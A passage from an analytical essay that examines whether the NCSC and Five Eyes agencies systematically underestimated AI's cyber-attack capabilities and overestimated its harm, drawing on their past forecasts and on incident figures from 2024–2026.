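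Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus would provide the fairest test. They publish a resolution rule with each question and record the date of every change in the forecast, so a scorer can measure accuracy and speed of revision. Someone could post the NCSC's forecasts to 2028 there as questions now. Compared with the agency, the crowd would have the advantage of knowing the Zero Energy results but the disadvantage of having no secret intelligence. If the crowd did as well or better, the NCSC's classified sources would seem to add little to this kind of forecast.

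### Do the errors lean one way?

When the agencies misjudged AI's capabilities, they underestimated them. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give attackers minimal help with moving through networks, and thought a shortage of training data would hold them back. In 2025 it thought skilled people would still be needed in advanced attacks, and that the gains with zero-days would go to groups able to adapt or build their own models. Events have weakened all four judgments. There is no clear public case of an agency overestimating what AI would be able to do by a certain date.

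Four errors in the same direction suggest a bias but don't prove one. If errors were equally likely in either direction, all four would fall on the same side about one time in eight. The four errors also aren't independent, because they all depend on how fast a few companies' models improved.

On harm, the agencies seem to have erred in the other direction, by overestimating it. The NCSC was almost certain in 2024 that AI would increase the volume of attacks, yet British incident reports fell during the period. According to the summary in Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the Five Eyes agencies warned in June 2026 that AI models were likely to increase the risk to businesses and governments "over the coming months". Three months later, Martin reported that there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches.

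More recent evidence weakens the case that agencies exaggerate harm. New Zealand's count of potentially serious incidents nearly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), on the suspected use of AI against government networks, says that other organisations in Canada and abroad had detected similar incidents. The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026), a Reuters story, links a worldwide surge in AI-driven hacking to a growing number of breaches. The June warning seemed premature in September but looks much better supported in December, so the agencies' mistake may have been about timing.

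Both leanings could come from the same mistaken assumption that harm follows quickly once a capability exists. Attackers need time to learn new tools, and many already get what they want with stolen passwords. An agency that assumes harm comes quickly will see little of it and conclude that the capability is still weak. When the capability does appear, the agency will expect harm within months.

The available evidence also makes two errors, underestimating capability and overestimating harm, easier to find than their opposites. One successful test can prove that an agency expected too little of AI, but failed tests cannot prove that AI is unable to do something, since a better-designed attempt might work. Attacks go uncounted when victims stay silent or investigators miss the signs of AI, so an agency that predicts more attacks can seem to have exaggerated, while an agency that predicts too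 few will not be found wrong until the missing cases come to light. Even unbiased agencies would therefore appear to make both errors. The agencies probably do underestimate capability, because this tendency shows up in their stated reasons as well as in their results. It is much less certain that they overestimate harm, and a few more quarters of incident figures could reverse that finding.
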